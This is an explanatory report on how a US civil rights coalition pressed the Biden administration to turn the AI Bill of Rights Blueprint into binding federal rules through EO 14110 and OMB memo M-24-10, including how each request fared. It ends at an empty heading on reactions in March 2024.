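# The Leadership Conference on Civil and Human Rights and the Biden administration's AI policy, 2021–2025

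## Who is the Leadership Conference, and what were the three Biden-era AI documents?

The Leadership Conference on Civil and Human Rights is a coalition of US civil rights organisations. Between 2021 and 2025 it pressed the White House to turn general principles about artificial intelligence (AI) into binding rules for federal agencies. Three Biden administration documents are relevant to this effort: the Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, a white paper of October 2022; Executive Order 14110 (EO 14110) of October 2023; and M-24-10, a memorandum that the Office of Management and Budget (OMB) sent to agencies in March 2024. The Blueprint was not binding, but M-24-10 set requirements that almost every federal agency had to meet before using certain kinds of AI.

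### The coalition and how it speaks

A. Philip Randolph, who led the Brotherhood of Sleeping Car Porters union, founded the Leadership Conference in 1950 with Roy Wilkins of the NAACP and Arnold Aronson of the National Jewish Community Relations Advisory Council, according to the coalition's *Strength in Coalition*. It began with 30 organisations and now has more than 240, according to its *About Us*. It is a 501(c)(4), a type of nonprofit that US tax law allows to lobby, and says it has coordinated national lobbying for every major civil rights law since 1957.

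The Leadership Conference's membership extends beyond groups known mainly for civil rights work. Its members, listed in *The Coalition*, include the NAACP and the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU), as well as the AFL-CIO labour federation, AARP, the American Library Association and the Sierra Club. To join, an organisation must share the coalition's values, work nationally and run a continuing civil rights programme.

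The coalition states its positions on technology mostly through joint letters, which members and allies sign individually. More than 80 other groups signed its October 2021 letter to the White House about AI (Leadership Conference, 2021). They included the research institute Data & Society and the magazine publisher Consumer Reports, neither of which is on the current member list. Only seven other organisations signed its 2023 comments to the National Telecommunications and Information Administration, a Commerce Department agency. Each letter therefore shows the position of its signatories, not necessarily that of all 240 organisations in the coalition.

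The coalition filed those 2023 comments jointly with its Media/Telecommunications Task Force, the group of members that handles communications and technology policy. Cheryl Leanza of the United Church of Christ Media Justice Ministry co-chaired the task force at the time.

In September 2023 the Leadership Conference Education Fund (2023), the coalition's education and research arm, announced the Center for Civil Rights and Technology, which was to lobby for civil rights in AI legislation and regulation, publish research, hold events and form an advisory board. Axios' *Civil rights group taps AI advisory council* (2024) reported that academics and leaders of member groups, such as the National Fair Housing Alliance, joined the board. The Education Fund and the Leadership Conference now run the Center jointly, and the Leadership Conference's *Center for Civil Rights and Technology* page lists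 its areas of work as AI and privacy, industry accountability and broadband access.

The Center had close ties to the administration it was lobbying. Its senior adviser at launch was Alondra Nelson, a former acting director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP), the office that wrote the Blueprint. A former deputy director of President Biden's Domestic Policy Council wrote the Leadership Conference's *When Machines Discriminate* (2026).

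### The civil rights principles of 2014 and 2020

The coalition was working on the subject, then usually called "big data", well before 2021. On 27 February 2014, during a 90-day White House review of big data, it joined 13 other groups in publishing a one-page statement. In the Leadership Conference's *Civil and Human Rights Orgs Speak Out for the First Time* (2014), the signatories called this the first time that national civil rights organisations had spoken publicly about privacy and big data.

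The statement, *Civil Rights Principles for the Era of Big Data*, has five headings:

- Stop high-tech profiling. Surveillance tools need clear limits and audits.
- Ensure fairness in automated decisions. Computerised decisions about jobs, health, education and lending "must be judged by its impact on real people", with independent review where necessary.
- Preserve constitutional principles, including search warrants and other independent oversight of the police.
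- Enhance individual control of personal information that companies hold.
- Protect people from inaccurate data, by disclosing the data behind important decisions and giving people a right to correct it.

The harms that prompted the statement were already happening. When the ACLU endorsed the principles, it cited an immigration status check whose persistent bias wrongly identified legal immigrants as ineligible to work. The fifth heading addresses this kind of situation, in which a person can lose a job because of an error in a database they have never seen.

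The Obama White House cited the principles in its report on big data that year, according to *Civil Rights Leaders Announce Principles to Protect Civil Rights and Technology* (2020), a press release from Open MIC, an advocacy group that signed the updated version.

That update, of 21 October 2020, has six headings. They call for an end to high-tech profiling, justice in automated decisions, respect for constitutional principles, technology that serves people who have historically faced discrimination, responsible corporate use of personal information with stronger individual rights over it, and transparent and accountable systems. The headings changed less from 2014 than the demands under them. In 2014 the signatories mostly asked for limits, audits and review. By 2020 they wanted some surveillance technologies never to be deployed, and they held that in many high-stakes decisions the best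 outcome was to use no automated tool. They also asked for an appeals process for any technology that significantly affects people's lives. Later disputes over federal AI rules were about much the same question of when an agency must stop using a system.

### Disparate impact

Both versions of the principles ask people to judge a system by its effects. US discrimination law also does this, through a doctrine called disparate impact. As Chiraag Bains explained in an article for the think tank Brookings, the doctrine lets people sue over a practice that harms a protected group more than others, without having to prove that anyone meant to discriminate.

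The leading case is *Griggs v. Duke Power Company* (1971). Duke Power, in North Carolina, required a high school diploma and passing scores on two aptitude tests for all but its lowest tier of jobs. The requirements were unrelated to the skills the jobs needed and excluded Black applicants at much higher rates. The Supreme Court ruled unanimously against the company. Courts then developed a three-step test, which the Leadership Conference's *The Origins of Disparate Impact and How it Works* sets out for employment cases. The plaintiff must first show a statistically significant disparity among qualified applicants. The employer must then prove that the requirement relates to the job. If the employer succeeds, the plaintiff can still win by showing that a less discriminatory method would serve the employer equally well.

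Suppose that 200 qualified people from group A and 200 from group B apply for a job, and a screening program passes 100 from group A (50%) and 60 from group B (30%). If both groups had the same underlying chance of passing, a difference this large would arise by luck less than once in 10,000 times, far below the 5% threshold that courts typically use. Now suppose that the program marks applicants down for gaps in their employment history. No one has to ask what the program's designers intended. If such gaps do not predict how well people do the job, the employer loses. If they do, the employer can generally keep the program, unless the plaintiff can point to an alternative, such as a work-sample test, that picks equally good workers and passes 100 people from group A and 92 from group B.

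This is much of the reason the doctrine appeals to the coalition. In *Disparate Impact as Uniquely Relevant in the Age of AI*, a chapter of *When Machines Discriminate*, the Leadership Conference argues that a model has no motive for a court to examine, and that the inner workings of many AI systems are secret or too complex for even their creators to follow. Statistics on outcomes may be the only evidence available. Congress wrote the doctrine into employment law in 1991, and other statutes apply versions of it to housing, credit and federally funded programmes, though the standards vary and some sectors have no such protection. President Trump has since directed federal agencies to stop using disparate impact liability (Banks et al., *Antidiscrimination Law in an AI-Pervaded World*, 2026).

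### The Blueprint: five principles and no legal force

OSTP published the Blueprint on 4 October 2022. OSTP's *Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights* sets out five principles:

- Safe and effective systems: developers should test a system before deployment and monitor it afterwards, and should be prepared not to deploy it.
- Algorithmic discrimination protections: designers and users should check for disparities and correct them. OSTP's definition of discrimination covers "unjustified different treatment or impacts", so it includes disparate impact.
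- Data privacy: systems should collect only the data they strictly need, and people should have a say in how others use it.
- Notice and explanation: people should know when an automated system is in use and why it reached a result that affects them.
- Human alternatives, consideration and fallback: people should be able to opt out where appropriate, and to reach a person who can fix mistakes.

OSTP intended the principles to cover any automated system, public or private, that could meaningfully affect people's rights, opportunities or access to critical services, including systems too simple to count as AI. They would apply to a landlord's tenant-screening software, for example, or a federal benefits system.

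OSTP wrote in the legal disclaimer in *About this Document* that the Blueprint "is non-binding and does not constitute U.S. government policy". It created no legally enforceable rights, and OSTP added that the principles might not suit some government uses, particularly in law enforcement. Its effect depended on others adopting it. In a launch post, OSTP (2022) suggested that policymakers could write the measures into law and that workers could use them to argue for better conditions.

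In *Anniversary of AI Executive Order Renews Call for Action*, K.J. Bagchi (2024), who leads the Center, traces a line from the coalition's 2014 principles through the Blueprint to EO 14110 and OMB's guidance. Friedler and Selbst (2025) give a similar history in *The OMB Artificial Intelligence Memoranda*, and Sorelle Friedler helped write the Blueprint. These accounts are useful, but they come from people with a stake in the story. Resemblance alone is weak evidence of the coalition's influence, because similar principles were widespread by 2022. Friedler and Selbst cite a 2019 review of 84 sets of AI principles, more than half of which included transparency, fairness, avoidance of harm, responsibility and privacy.

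### The executive order and the OMB memorandum

An executive order is a president's instruction to the executive branch. It can reach private companies only through powers agencies already have under statute, and a later president can revoke it with a signature. In EO 14110, published on 1 November 2023 (Federal Register, 2023), President Biden directed departments and agencies to follow eight principles. He also told OMB to issue guidance with minimum risk management practices for government uses of AI that affect people's rights or safety.

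OMB is the White House office that oversees how agencies operate, and its memoranda turn a president's general instructions into tasks with deadlines. Friedler and Selbst call such memoranda "intermediate instruments," specific enough for an agency to follow and for OMB to check, yet general enough to cover both a veterans' suicide risk model and a program that detects invasive bullfrogs. *Advancing Governance, Innovation, and Risk Management for Agency Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2024), OMB's memorandum M-24-10, required agencies to apply minimum practices to AI that affects rights or safety, or stop using it.

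M-24-10 applied to AI that agencies developed, used or bought, including systems that contractors ran on their behalf. It excluded AI in national security systems and did not govern private companies' own use of AI or the regulations that agencies write for companies. A bank that scored loan applicants with a model had no duties under M-24-10, but an agency that bought the same model to decide who received a federal loan did. OMB also stated that the memorandum created no rights or obligations for the public. Someone treated unfairly by an agency's AI could not sue over a breach of M-24-10 and would have to rely on other law, such as anti-discrimination statutes.

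Bagchi hoped that the government's buying power would make up for some of this, since a company that changes a product for its largest customer may find it simpler to sell everyone the same version, but wrote that "we can't count on that happening in every case".

The AI in Government Act of 2020 had already required OMB to issue guidance before President Biden's order did. The act also required OMB to take public input and address bias in agencies' AI. OMB had not issued a memorandum by 2022, so Congress essentially repeated the instruction in the Advancing American AI Act, as Friedler and Selbst recount.

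The two statutes define "agency" to include independent regulators such as the Federal Trade Commission, which EO 14110's definition left out, so M-24-10 covered more of the government than the order did. The statutes also required some OMB guidance on agencies' use of AI, even if a president revoked EO 14110. The minimum practices were more vulnerable to a revocation because the specific instruction to write them came from the order.

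### Chronology, October 2021 to April 2025

- 8 October 2021: Eric Lander and Alondra Nelson of OSTP call in *Wired* for a bill of rights for an AI-powered world.
- 27 October 2021: The Leadership Conference and its allies write to Susan Rice, director of the White House Domestic Policy Council, asking the administration to make civil rights a priority in AI policy.
- 4 October 2022: OSTP publishes the Blueprint.
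- December 2022: The Advancing American AI Act becomes law.
- 7 September 2023: The Education Fund launches the Center for Civil Rights and Technology.
- 30 October 2023: President Biden signs EO 14110.
- 1 November 2023: OMB publishes a draft of its memorandum and takes comments until 5 December.
- 28 March 2024: OMB issues M-24-10.
- 24 September 2024: OMB (2024) issues M-24-18, a companion memorandum on how agencies buy AI.
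- 1 December 2024: Agencies reach the deadline for applying the minimum practices.
- 20 January 2025: President Trump revokes EO 14110, according to a note in the U.S. Code's *15 U.S.C. Chapter 119*.
- 23 January 2025: President Trump signs Executive Order 14179, printed in the Federal Register (2025), and tells his advisers to review everything agencies had done under EO 14110.
- 3 April 2025: OMB issues M-25-21, which rescinds and replaces M-24-10.

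## How did the coalition press for binding rules before the executive order?

Between October 2021 and September 2023, the Leadership Conference and its allies sent the White House four main letters on AI and civil rights. They first asked officials to make the subject a priority, and by the last letter they were asking the president to order every federal agency, contractor and grant recipient to follow the Blueprint. EO 14110 led to binding rules for agencies, drawn partly from the Blueprint, but the order applied to contractors only in part and to grant recipients hardly at all.

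### The letter to Susan Rice and the Blueprint, 2021–2022

On 27 October 2021 the Leadership Conference (2021) and 83 other organisations wrote to Susan Rice, director of the Domestic Policy Council. They complained that the Biden administration had not pursued "a public and proactive agenda" on AI and civil rights. Executive orders and guidance from President Trump's first term were still in force, and the signatories thought these prioritised expanding AI over protecting people from its harms. They acknowledged in a footnote that some agencies had taken useful steps on their own, but saw no government-wide strategy.

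The signatories had four requests:

- Make it a priority to assess how technology can worsen inequity, and help agencies respond through policy, regulation and enforcement.
- Consult civil rights organisations, consumer advocates, unions and the people affected.
- Spend federal AI research money on measures against discrimination, and on making the technology industry more diverse.
- Work with agencies so that federal and federally funded programmes using AI comply with anti-discrimination law.

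The signatories mainly wanted someone senior in the White House to take charge of AI policy, because they feared the technology industry would otherwise continue to dominate it. None of their requests was for a specific new rule about when an agency could use an AI system.

OSTP published the Blueprint a year later. In the Leadership Conference's *AI Bill of Rights Blueprint Can Protect Individuals from Bias and Discrimination* (2022), Maya Wiley, the coalition's president and chief executive, commended the administration for a "major effort" and recalled that the coalition had urged it to act. She added that the way governments put the proposals into practice "will determine whether the blueprint delivers on its intended outcomes". The White House quoted Wiley among the Blueprint's supporters in *What They Are Saying* (2022). The Blueprint was not binding, and the coalition's requests in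 2023 were largely aimed at changing that.

### The letters of 2023

On 16 February 2023, President Biden signed Executive Order 14091 (EO 14091), the White House's *Executive Order on Further Advancing Racial Equity and Support for Underserved Communities* (2023), which was binding but very general. It directed agencies to design, buy and use AI "in a manner that advances equity", according to Washington Technology's *Biden's equity executive order includes data, AI provisions* (2023), and to consider involving their civil rights offices. It also contained the definition of algorithmic discrimination that OMB later used in M-24-10, as Friedler and Selbst note. The Blueprint had the practical detail the order lacked, such as what to test for and when to abandon a system. The coalition wanted OMB to combine the order's binding force with the Blueprint's detail.

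In May 2023, the White House announced that OMB would publish draft guidance on agencies' use of AI later that year. On 13 June, the Leadership Conference's *Next Steps to Advance Equity and Civil Rights in Artificial Intelligence* (2023), a letter with 63 signatories, asked that this guidance require the steps in the Blueprint for every automated system that the government "develops, deploys, uses, acquires, or otherwise funds". The letter was addressed to Arati Prabhakar of OSTP, Shalanda Young of OMB and Neera Tanden, who had succeeded Rice. It also asked OMB to take public comments, and cited EO 14091 and the two statutes on agencies' AI as reasons to act.

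The word "funds" would have extended the rules beyond the agencies. For example, a city that used a federal grant to buy software for assigning housing would have had to follow them.

The June signatories also wanted agencies to keep promises they had made when OSTP launched the Blueprint, including guidance from the Department of Housing and Urban Development (HUD) on the algorithms that landlords use to screen tenants. They asked other agencies for more guidance on hiring software and workplace surveillance, and asked the Justice Department to attend to the racial effects of the police technology it funds. They also called for sustained public engagement, with a role for affected communities. Separately, the Leadership Conference and its Media/Telecommunications Task Force answered OSTP's 2023 request for information on national AI priorities.

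In July the White House disclosed that it was preparing an executive order on AI, and the coalition asked for more. On 3 August nine organisations wrote to President Biden and Vice President Harris on the letterhead of the Center for American Progress (2023), a think tank. The other eight were the Leadership Conference, the Center for Democracy & Technology, Data & Society, the Lawyers' Committee for Civil Rights Under Law, the NAACP, Public Citizen, Public Knowledge and UnidosUS. In June the coalition had treated OMB guidance as the way to make the Blueprint binding. The nine groups now wrote that guidance alone was "not sufficient". They wanted the president to bind the government by executive order, with OMB then giving agencies detailed instructions on each principle. Their requests were:

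- The order should bind all federal agencies, contractors and grant recipients to the Blueprint. Agencies and contractors should not deploy systems that fall short of it, and should stop using any they already have.
- It should have no exemption for law enforcement or national security. State and local police who buy a system with federal grant money should also have to comply.
- Agencies should submit plans within 90 days and finish implementation within a year.
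- A body such as a new White House council on AI should coordinate the work. Agencies should disclose more in their use case inventories, and an annual report should assess each agency's progress.
- Agencies and contractors should adopt data minimisation standards, which limit the data they collect to what a service needs.

The groups spelled out what complying with the principle on discrimination would involve. Developers would use representative data and make systems accessible to disabled people. Agencies and contractors would test for disparities before and after deployment, and independent assessors would report their results in plain language. Anita Banerji, who led the coalition's media and technology work, said in the Leadership Conference's *Civil Rights, Tech Groups Call on Biden to Protect Public* (2023) that the order must cover systems that agencies "use, procure, or fund".

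The nine groups also refused to accept the AI Risk Management Framework, a voluntary guide from the Commerce Department's National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), as a substitute. Friedler and Selbst explain that NIST lets each organisation decide how much risk it will tolerate, so one with a high tolerance can follow the framework and do little or nothing about a danger it has identified. They contrast this with the Blueprint, in which OSTP named particular harms, such as discrimination and loss of access to services, and expected protection against them.

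On 5 September more than 60 organisations sent the president and vice president a follow-up letter, again on the letterhead of the Center for American Progress (2023). Labour unions and consumer groups joined the original nine. The signatories repeated the main requests, asked for new regulations to put the Blueprint into effect, and warned that merely including the Blueprint in OMB's guidance would not satisfy them. Axios covered the letter in *Biden pressured to make AI Bill of Rights binding policy* (2023).

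### What EO 14110 granted, narrowed and left out

The main concession is in section 10.1 of EO 14110, the White House's *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2023). President Biden gave OMB 150 days to issue its guidance on minimum practices. These were to include, where appropriate, "practices derived from OSTP's Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights" and from NIST's framework. He listed six:

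- consulting the public
- assessing data quality
- assessing and mitigating disparate impacts and algorithmic discrimination
- giving notice that AI is in use
- monitoring deployed systems continuously
- offering human consideration and remedies after adverse decisions.

This was close to what the coalition had requested in June, but it fell short of the requests in the August and September letters. The president told OMB to turn parts of the Blueprint into rules instead of making the Blueprint itself binding, roughly the approach the September signatories had said would be insufficient. The six practices also left out the Blueprint's data privacy principle, its call for explanations and its opt-out option, although OMB was free to add to the list. The order did not bind independent regulators, though the president "encouraged" them to act in some areas.

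The order covered contractors mainly as suppliers. OMB had to recommend how agencies should apply the minimum practices to AI they buy, and then develop a way to align agencies' AI contracts with its guidance. For contractors' own use of AI, section 7.3 required the Labor Department to publish guidance within a year on avoiding discrimination in hiring. If a company sold an agency a model for detecting benefit fraud and also used AI to screen its own job applicants, the minimum practices could apply to the fraud model through the agency using it. For the hiring software, the company would get guidance on non-discrimination but would have no duty to follow the Blueprint.

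Neither the civil rights section of the order nor section 10.1 required grant recipients in general to follow the Blueprint. The closest provisions concerned public benefits that states and localities administer. The Department of Health and Human Services had to publish a plan on how states and localities use automated systems in those programmes, to promote notice to recipients, checks for unjust denials and appeals to human reviewers. The Agriculture Department had to issue guidance on similar points for its own benefit programmes, including food assistance. These provisions could matter a great deal to someone who wrongly loses food assistance, but they would not affect a police department that buys a surveillance system with a federal grant, which was one of the cases the nine groups had in mind.

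Section 10.1 excluded AI in national security systems and left it to a separate memorandum. It had no general exemption for federal law enforcement, so the minimum practices could still apply to an investigative agency's facial recognition software, for example. The president was more cautious elsewhere. Section 7.2 directed agencies to prevent discrimination by AI in federal programmes and benefits, but not in their civil or criminal enforcement work. He asked the attorney general to report within a year on the use of AI in criminal justice, including sentencing, bail, police surveillance and predictive policing, and to recommend best practices. The attorney general also had to convene the heads of federal civil rights offices within 90 days to discuss how to use their powers against algorithmic discrimination.

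The order dealt with several of the coalition's narrower requests as follows.

| Request | EO 14110 |
|---|---|
| A White House council on AI | Section 12 created one. |
| Agency plans within 90 days and full implementation within a year | The order had no such timetable. OMB later gave agencies until 1 December 2024, 13 months after the order, to apply the minimum practices. |
| Fuller use case inventories and an annual progress report | OMB had to expand reporting on risk management "as appropriate". Section 10.1 did not require an annual report on each agency's progress with the Blueprint. |
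| HUD guidance on tenant screening | HUD had 180 days to issue it. |
| Guidance on workplace surveillance | The Labor Department had 180 days to publish best practices for employers, including on the data they collect about workers. |
| Data minimisation standards | The privacy section did not include them. It told OMB to examine how agencies buy and use commercial data about people. |

In *White House AI Executive Order Is Promising First Step* (2023), the Leadership Conference welcomed the order but said that comprehensive legislation was still necessary. The Lawyers' Committee for Civil Rights Under Law, a member of the coalition and one of the nine August signatories, also welcomed the order but objected that the government needed to do more about harmful uses of AI by law enforcement. The objection seems fair, since the president mostly asked for a report on the uses of AI that can deprive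 people of their liberty.

### How much influence did the coalition have?

The coalition plausibly influenced the order. The president cited the Blueprint, required protections against disparate impact and created the kind of council the August signatories had suggested. The June list included HUD's guidance on tenant screening, although HUD had already promised it.

Friedler and Selbst also describe how the coalition's ideas could have reached the White House. David Robinson and Harlan Yu of Upturn, a technology policy nonprofit, were technical advisers on the 2014 civil rights principles. Both spoke that year at the first academic meeting on fairness, accountability and transparency in machine learning. Researchers from that community, including Sorelle Friedler, published their own principles in 2016. Friedler later joined OSTP, co-wrote the Blueprint and contributed to M-24-10, so this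 is partly an insider's account. The closest textual parallels Friedler and Selbst find, between the Blueprint and M-24-10, are good evidence that OSTP influenced OMB but much weaker evidence that the coalition influenced either.

Alondra Nelson led the work on the Blueprint and then advised the coalition's Center, which suggests that the two sides trusted each other. Her advisory role cannot explain the Blueprint, which came out 11 months before the Center launched. Nor does it show whether the coalition persuaded Nelson of anything or she persuaded the coalition.

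The timing also suggests that the 2021 letter deserves little credit for the Blueprint. *Americans Need a Bill of Rights for an AI-Powered World* (Lander and Nelson, 2021) had publicly proposed the idea 19 days before the coalition wrote to Rice, and the letter cited the article. The coalition's earlier principles may have helped shape the proposal, but so may the many similar documents then in circulation.

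The two statutes already required OMB to issue some memorandum, although the instruction to draw on the Blueprint came from the president. OMB published a 26-page draft only two days after he signed the order, and Friedler and Selbst conclude that work on it had clearly begun earlier. The August and September letters therefore probably came too late to change the guidance's basic design. The June letter was more likely to have influenced it, though the White House had already announced the guidance by then.

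Many others made similar requests. In July 2022, a working group of civil rights, technology and research organisations had sent Rice, Nelson and two colleagues a memo, the ACLU's *Recommendations to the Interagency Policy Committee on AI and Equity* (2022). On the same day as the nine-group letter, the ACLU wrote separately to Vice President Harris in *Centering Equity, Safety, and Non-Discrimination in an Executive Order on AI* (2023). Four days later, in Upturn's *Letter to the Biden-Harris Administration on their forthcoming AI Executive Order* (2023), several groups called for the order to advance anti-discrimination testing. On 11 October, 16 members of Congress urged the president to incorporate the Blueprint into the order, according to Senator Markey's office (2023). After he signed it, Jayapal and Markey applauded the administration for "heeding our call" (*Jayapal, Markey Statement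 on President Biden's AI Executive Order*, 2023).

These efforts were connected to the coalition's. The ACLU and Upturn had both signed the June letter, and Markey's office said the congressional letter echoed the call from more than 60 civil society groups. It makes more sense to credit a broad campaign, with the Leadership Conference as a leading organiser, than to divide the credit among its members.

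The campaign appears to have won little that the administration was not already planning. The president did not bind grant recipients to the Blueprint, include national security systems, require plans within 90 days or set data minimisation standards. The AI council is a partial exception, though a president giving tasks to dozens of agencies would probably have needed one anyway. The campaign's most plausible effect was to help keep the Blueprint in use as a source of rules when officials could have relied on NIST's more flexible framework alone. This is inferred from the content and timing of the documents, and the evidence would be much stronger with an account from the officials who drafted the order.

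## What did the coalition ask of the OMB memorandum, and what did it get?

OMB's draft memo already contained much of what the coalition had sought, so in December 2023 the coalition mainly asked OMB not to weaken it and to set tighter limits on exceptions. In the final memo, M-24-10, OMB kept the draft's basic design and made agencies publish their waivers, but left waiver decisions to each agency's Chief AI Officer. OMB also narrowed the definition of rights-impacting AI and declined to extend the rules to states that spend federal money.

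### How M-24-10 worked

An agency first had to decide whether a use of AI met OMB's two conditions for being rights-impacting. The AI's output had to be "a principal basis" for a decision or action about a specific person or entity. The decision or action also had to have a legal, material, binding or similarly significant effect on their civil rights or privacy, their equal opportunities in areas such as housing and employment, or their access to critical government services. Even a very simple statistical model could count as AI, but software that only followed rules written by people did not.

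OMB also presumed 14 groups of uses to be rights-impacting. They included facial recognition by law enforcement, immigration risk assessments, tenant screening, hiring, medical diagnosis, credit scoring and decisions about government benefits. The presumption applied if the AI would control or "significantly influence" the outcome, which is arguably a lower bar than being a principal basis for it. A Chief AI Officer could still find that a particular system did not meet the definition, but this required a documented risk assessment, a report to OMB within 30 days and a public summary.

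Before using any rights-impacting or safety-impacting AI, an agency had to complete three steps:

- Write an impact assessment covering the AI's purpose and expected benefit, its risks, and the quality of its data. If the benefits did not meaningfully outweigh the risks, the agency was not supposed to use it.
- Test the AI in conditions as close as possible to those of real use.
- Have an office that had not been directly involved in developing the system review the results. This office could be inside the agency.

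Once the AI was in use, the agency had to monitor it, review its risks at least once a year, train the staff who operated it and identify decisions that needed extra human oversight. It also had to describe the system in plain language in its use case inventory.

Rights-impacting AI came with further duties:

- **Discrimination.** The agency had to check whether the model performed significantly worse for some demographic groups, and whether it could be using other information as a proxy for a trait such as race. It had to mitigate harmful disparities, and stop using the AI for decisions if it could not adequately reduce a risk of unlawful discrimination.
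- **Consultation.** It had to consult affected communities and use what they told it.
- **Notice.** It had to tell people when the AI led to an adverse decision about them, how to contact the agency and, where applicable, how to appeal.
- **Human review.** Where practicable, it had to give people who contested a result timely consideration by a person.
- **Opting out.** Where practicable, it had to let people choose a human alternative. This did not apply to AI used solely for fraud detection, cybersecurity incidents or criminal investigations.

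A Chief AI Officer could waive any of these practices for a particular system, but only after concluding in writing that the practice would increase the overall risk to people's safety or rights, or would be "an unacceptable impediment" to essential agency work.

Agencies had until 1 December 2024 to comply or stop using the AI. OMB's draft had proposed 1 August, which many commenters thought too soon. An agency that could not meet the December date could ask OMB for a single extension of up to a year. One commenter doubted that OMB had the legal authority to make agencies stop using AI. OMB answered that the two AI statutes and its older powers over government information technology supported the rule.

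### Wording from the Blueprint

Friedler and Selbst compare the texts and show that some of these duties came almost directly from the Blueprint. In both documents, testing should follow "domain-specific best practices, when available", and people who want to contest a result should have a "fallback and escalation system". The three kinds of effect that make AI rights-impacting also closely match the Blueprint's description of the systems it covers.

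OMB changed some of what it borrowed from the Blueprint. The White House's *Human Alternatives, Consideration and Fallback* called for ways to opt out "in favor of a human alternative, where appropriate". OMB kept the first part of the phrase but required an opt-out only "where practicable", so an agency could cite cost or difficulty as well as suitability. The Blueprint's scope was also wider, because it did not depend on whether a system's output was a principal basis for a decision.

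OMB mostly left out the Blueprint's data privacy principle. Friedler and Selbst report anecdotally that some officials thought the Privacy Act of 1974 already did everything necessary, which made new privacy rules hard to justify inside the government.

### The comments of 5 December 2023

In the *Leadership Conference OMB AI Guidance Memo Comments* (2023), 39 organisations, including the Leadership Conference, called the draft's requirements "appropriate and reasonable". They particularly wanted OMB to keep the duty to consider disparate impact and the broad list of presumed uses.

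The signatories' main worry was the Chief AI Officer's control over waivers. In the draft, a waiver lasted for as long as the agency used the AI, unless the officer revoked it. The same officer would both promote AI within the agency and decide when its safeguards could be set aside. The signatories wanted another senior official to be able to hear appeals. They also wanted agencies to look for less harmful alternatives before granting a waiver, and to suspend a system if new evidence showed it was hurting people.

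The signatories also made requests about public benefits. They argued that the draft's notice and remedy rules fell short of constitutional due process, which limits how the government can take benefits away from people. They also asked OMB to cover federal grants, pointing out that states and localities make most benefits decisions.

OMB received 208 submissions and answered them by topic, without naming the commenters, in its *Guidance on Advancing Governance, Innovation, and Risk Management for Agency Use* (2024). The results below therefore come from comparing the coalition's requests with the draft, the final text and OMB's explanations.

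| Request | Draft memo | M-24-10 and OMB's response | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep the disparate impact duty | Test for disparities; do not use the AI if they cannot be adequately mitigated | Kept the test, but limited this duty to stop to unlawful discrimination | Partly granted |
| Keep the broad list of uses | 11 groups of uses | 14 groups of uses | Granted |
| Allow appeals against waivers to another senior official | No appeal | No appeal; OMB relied on publication and yearly checks | Not granted |
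| Make waivers expire | Waivers lasted as long as the AI's use | No expiry, but the Chief AI Officer had to certify each year that a waiver was still valid | Partly granted |
| Consider less harmful alternatives before a waiver | No such duty | No such duty | Not granted |
| Make waivers public | Reports to OMB, with some details in inventories | A public summary of each waiver and its justification, where the law allowed | Granted |
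| Let the public ask for a use to be designated as rights-impacting | No process | No process; OMB said it could already update its memoranda | Not granted |
| Cover federal grants, especially to states | Not covered | Outside the scope; OMB encouraged agencies to consider the practices when setting grant criteria | Not granted |
| Give guidance on testing, including what counts as "fair" | No thresholds | No thresholds, but OMB promised shared templates and testing resources | Partly granted |
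| Meet due process standards in benefits decisions | Notice "where practicable"; human review required | Firmer duty to give notice, weaker duty of human review; OMB said due process applied anyway | Partly granted |
| Develop best practices for benefits programmes that agencies oversee | None | None | Not granted |
| Consider the effects of AI on disabled people | No specific duty | No general duty, but the list now included decisions on workplace accommodations | Partly granted |
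| Publish readable inventories and annual progress reports | "Generally accessible" descriptions | Plain-language descriptions, but no annual progress reports; OMB rejected stricter inventory rules | Partly granted |
| Engage the public regularly | Consult affected groups "to the extent practicable" | Removed that qualification, but only encouraged ongoing consultation | Partly granted |
| Fully fund AI governance and civil rights offices | Agency heads had to consider resources | Much the same | Not granted |

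By this count, OMB granted two of the 15 requests, partly granted seven and did not grant six. The count understates what the coalition got because it leaves out most of the draft requirements that the signatories supported and OMB kept, such as impact assessments and independent evaluation.

The result on disparate impact is hard to classify. OMB replaced the draft's separate heading for "assessing and mitigating disparate impacts" with broader language on equity and algorithmic discrimination. In both versions, the test concerned the model's performance, such as its accuracy for different groups. A model can be equally accurate for two groups and still turn down far more people in one of them, and a disparate impact claim usually starts from such a gap. Agencies did have to mitigate disparities that would "decrease equity", which could cover such a case, but OMB did not define how large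 a gap was acceptable.

Testing also depended on demographic data. Some commenters told OMB that agencies would struggle to collect it, while others worried that collecting it would threaten people's privacy. OMB responded by focusing the testing duty on data that agencies could readily use. This was a reasonable compromise on privacy, but an agency with no record of applicants' race could find it hard to tell whether its model treated applicants differently by race.

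Many other groups had asked for similar changes. The Center for Democracy & Technology's *Priorities for Office of Management & Budget Memorandum* summarises the requests of nine organisations, including the Leadership Conference. Several wanted time limits on waivers or yearly reviews, and others asked OMB to keep the full list of presumed uses. The coalition may have helped win the new rules on waivers, but the documents are not enough to separate its influence from that of the other groups.

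OMB also turned down more ambitious proposals from other commenters to ban particular uses, such as predictive policing or emotion recognition, and to commit in advance to tying agencies' budgets to compliance.

### What industry wanted

The software industry wanted the opposite of what the coalition wanted on several points. SIIA, a trade association with nearly 400 member companies, supported a risk-based approach in its *Submission of the Software & Information Industry Association* (2023) but argued that the draft treated "virtually all applications as high-risk". It feared that agencies would give up on useful, low-risk AI because the paperwork would take too much time and money.

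SIIA wanted the definition of rights-impacting AI to exclude systems that were only "incidental or accessory" to a decision. OMB's draft covered AI whose output was "a basis" for a decision affecting an individual or community. The final version required the output to be "a principal basis" for a decision about a specific individual or entity. OMB explained that it had adjusted the language after some commenters thought its definitions could catch innocuous uses. The change was close to what SIIA had asked for, though OMB did not say whose comments had persuaded it.

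The new wording could matter for a model that forecasts crime by neighbourhood, because such a model can affect everyone who lives there without being the basis for a decision about any one of them. Crime forecasting stayed on the list of uses presumed to affect rights, but a Chief AI Officer now had a better argument for exempting a particular system.

SIIA had mixed success with its other requests. It called independent evaluation "extremely burdensome" and preferred self-assessment for most systems, but OMB kept the requirement. SIIA also wanted to limit notice and opt-out rights in fraud detection. OMB exempted AI used only for fraud detection from the opt-out, but named "deeming a transaction fraudulent" as a decision that required notice.

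### Reactions in March 2024

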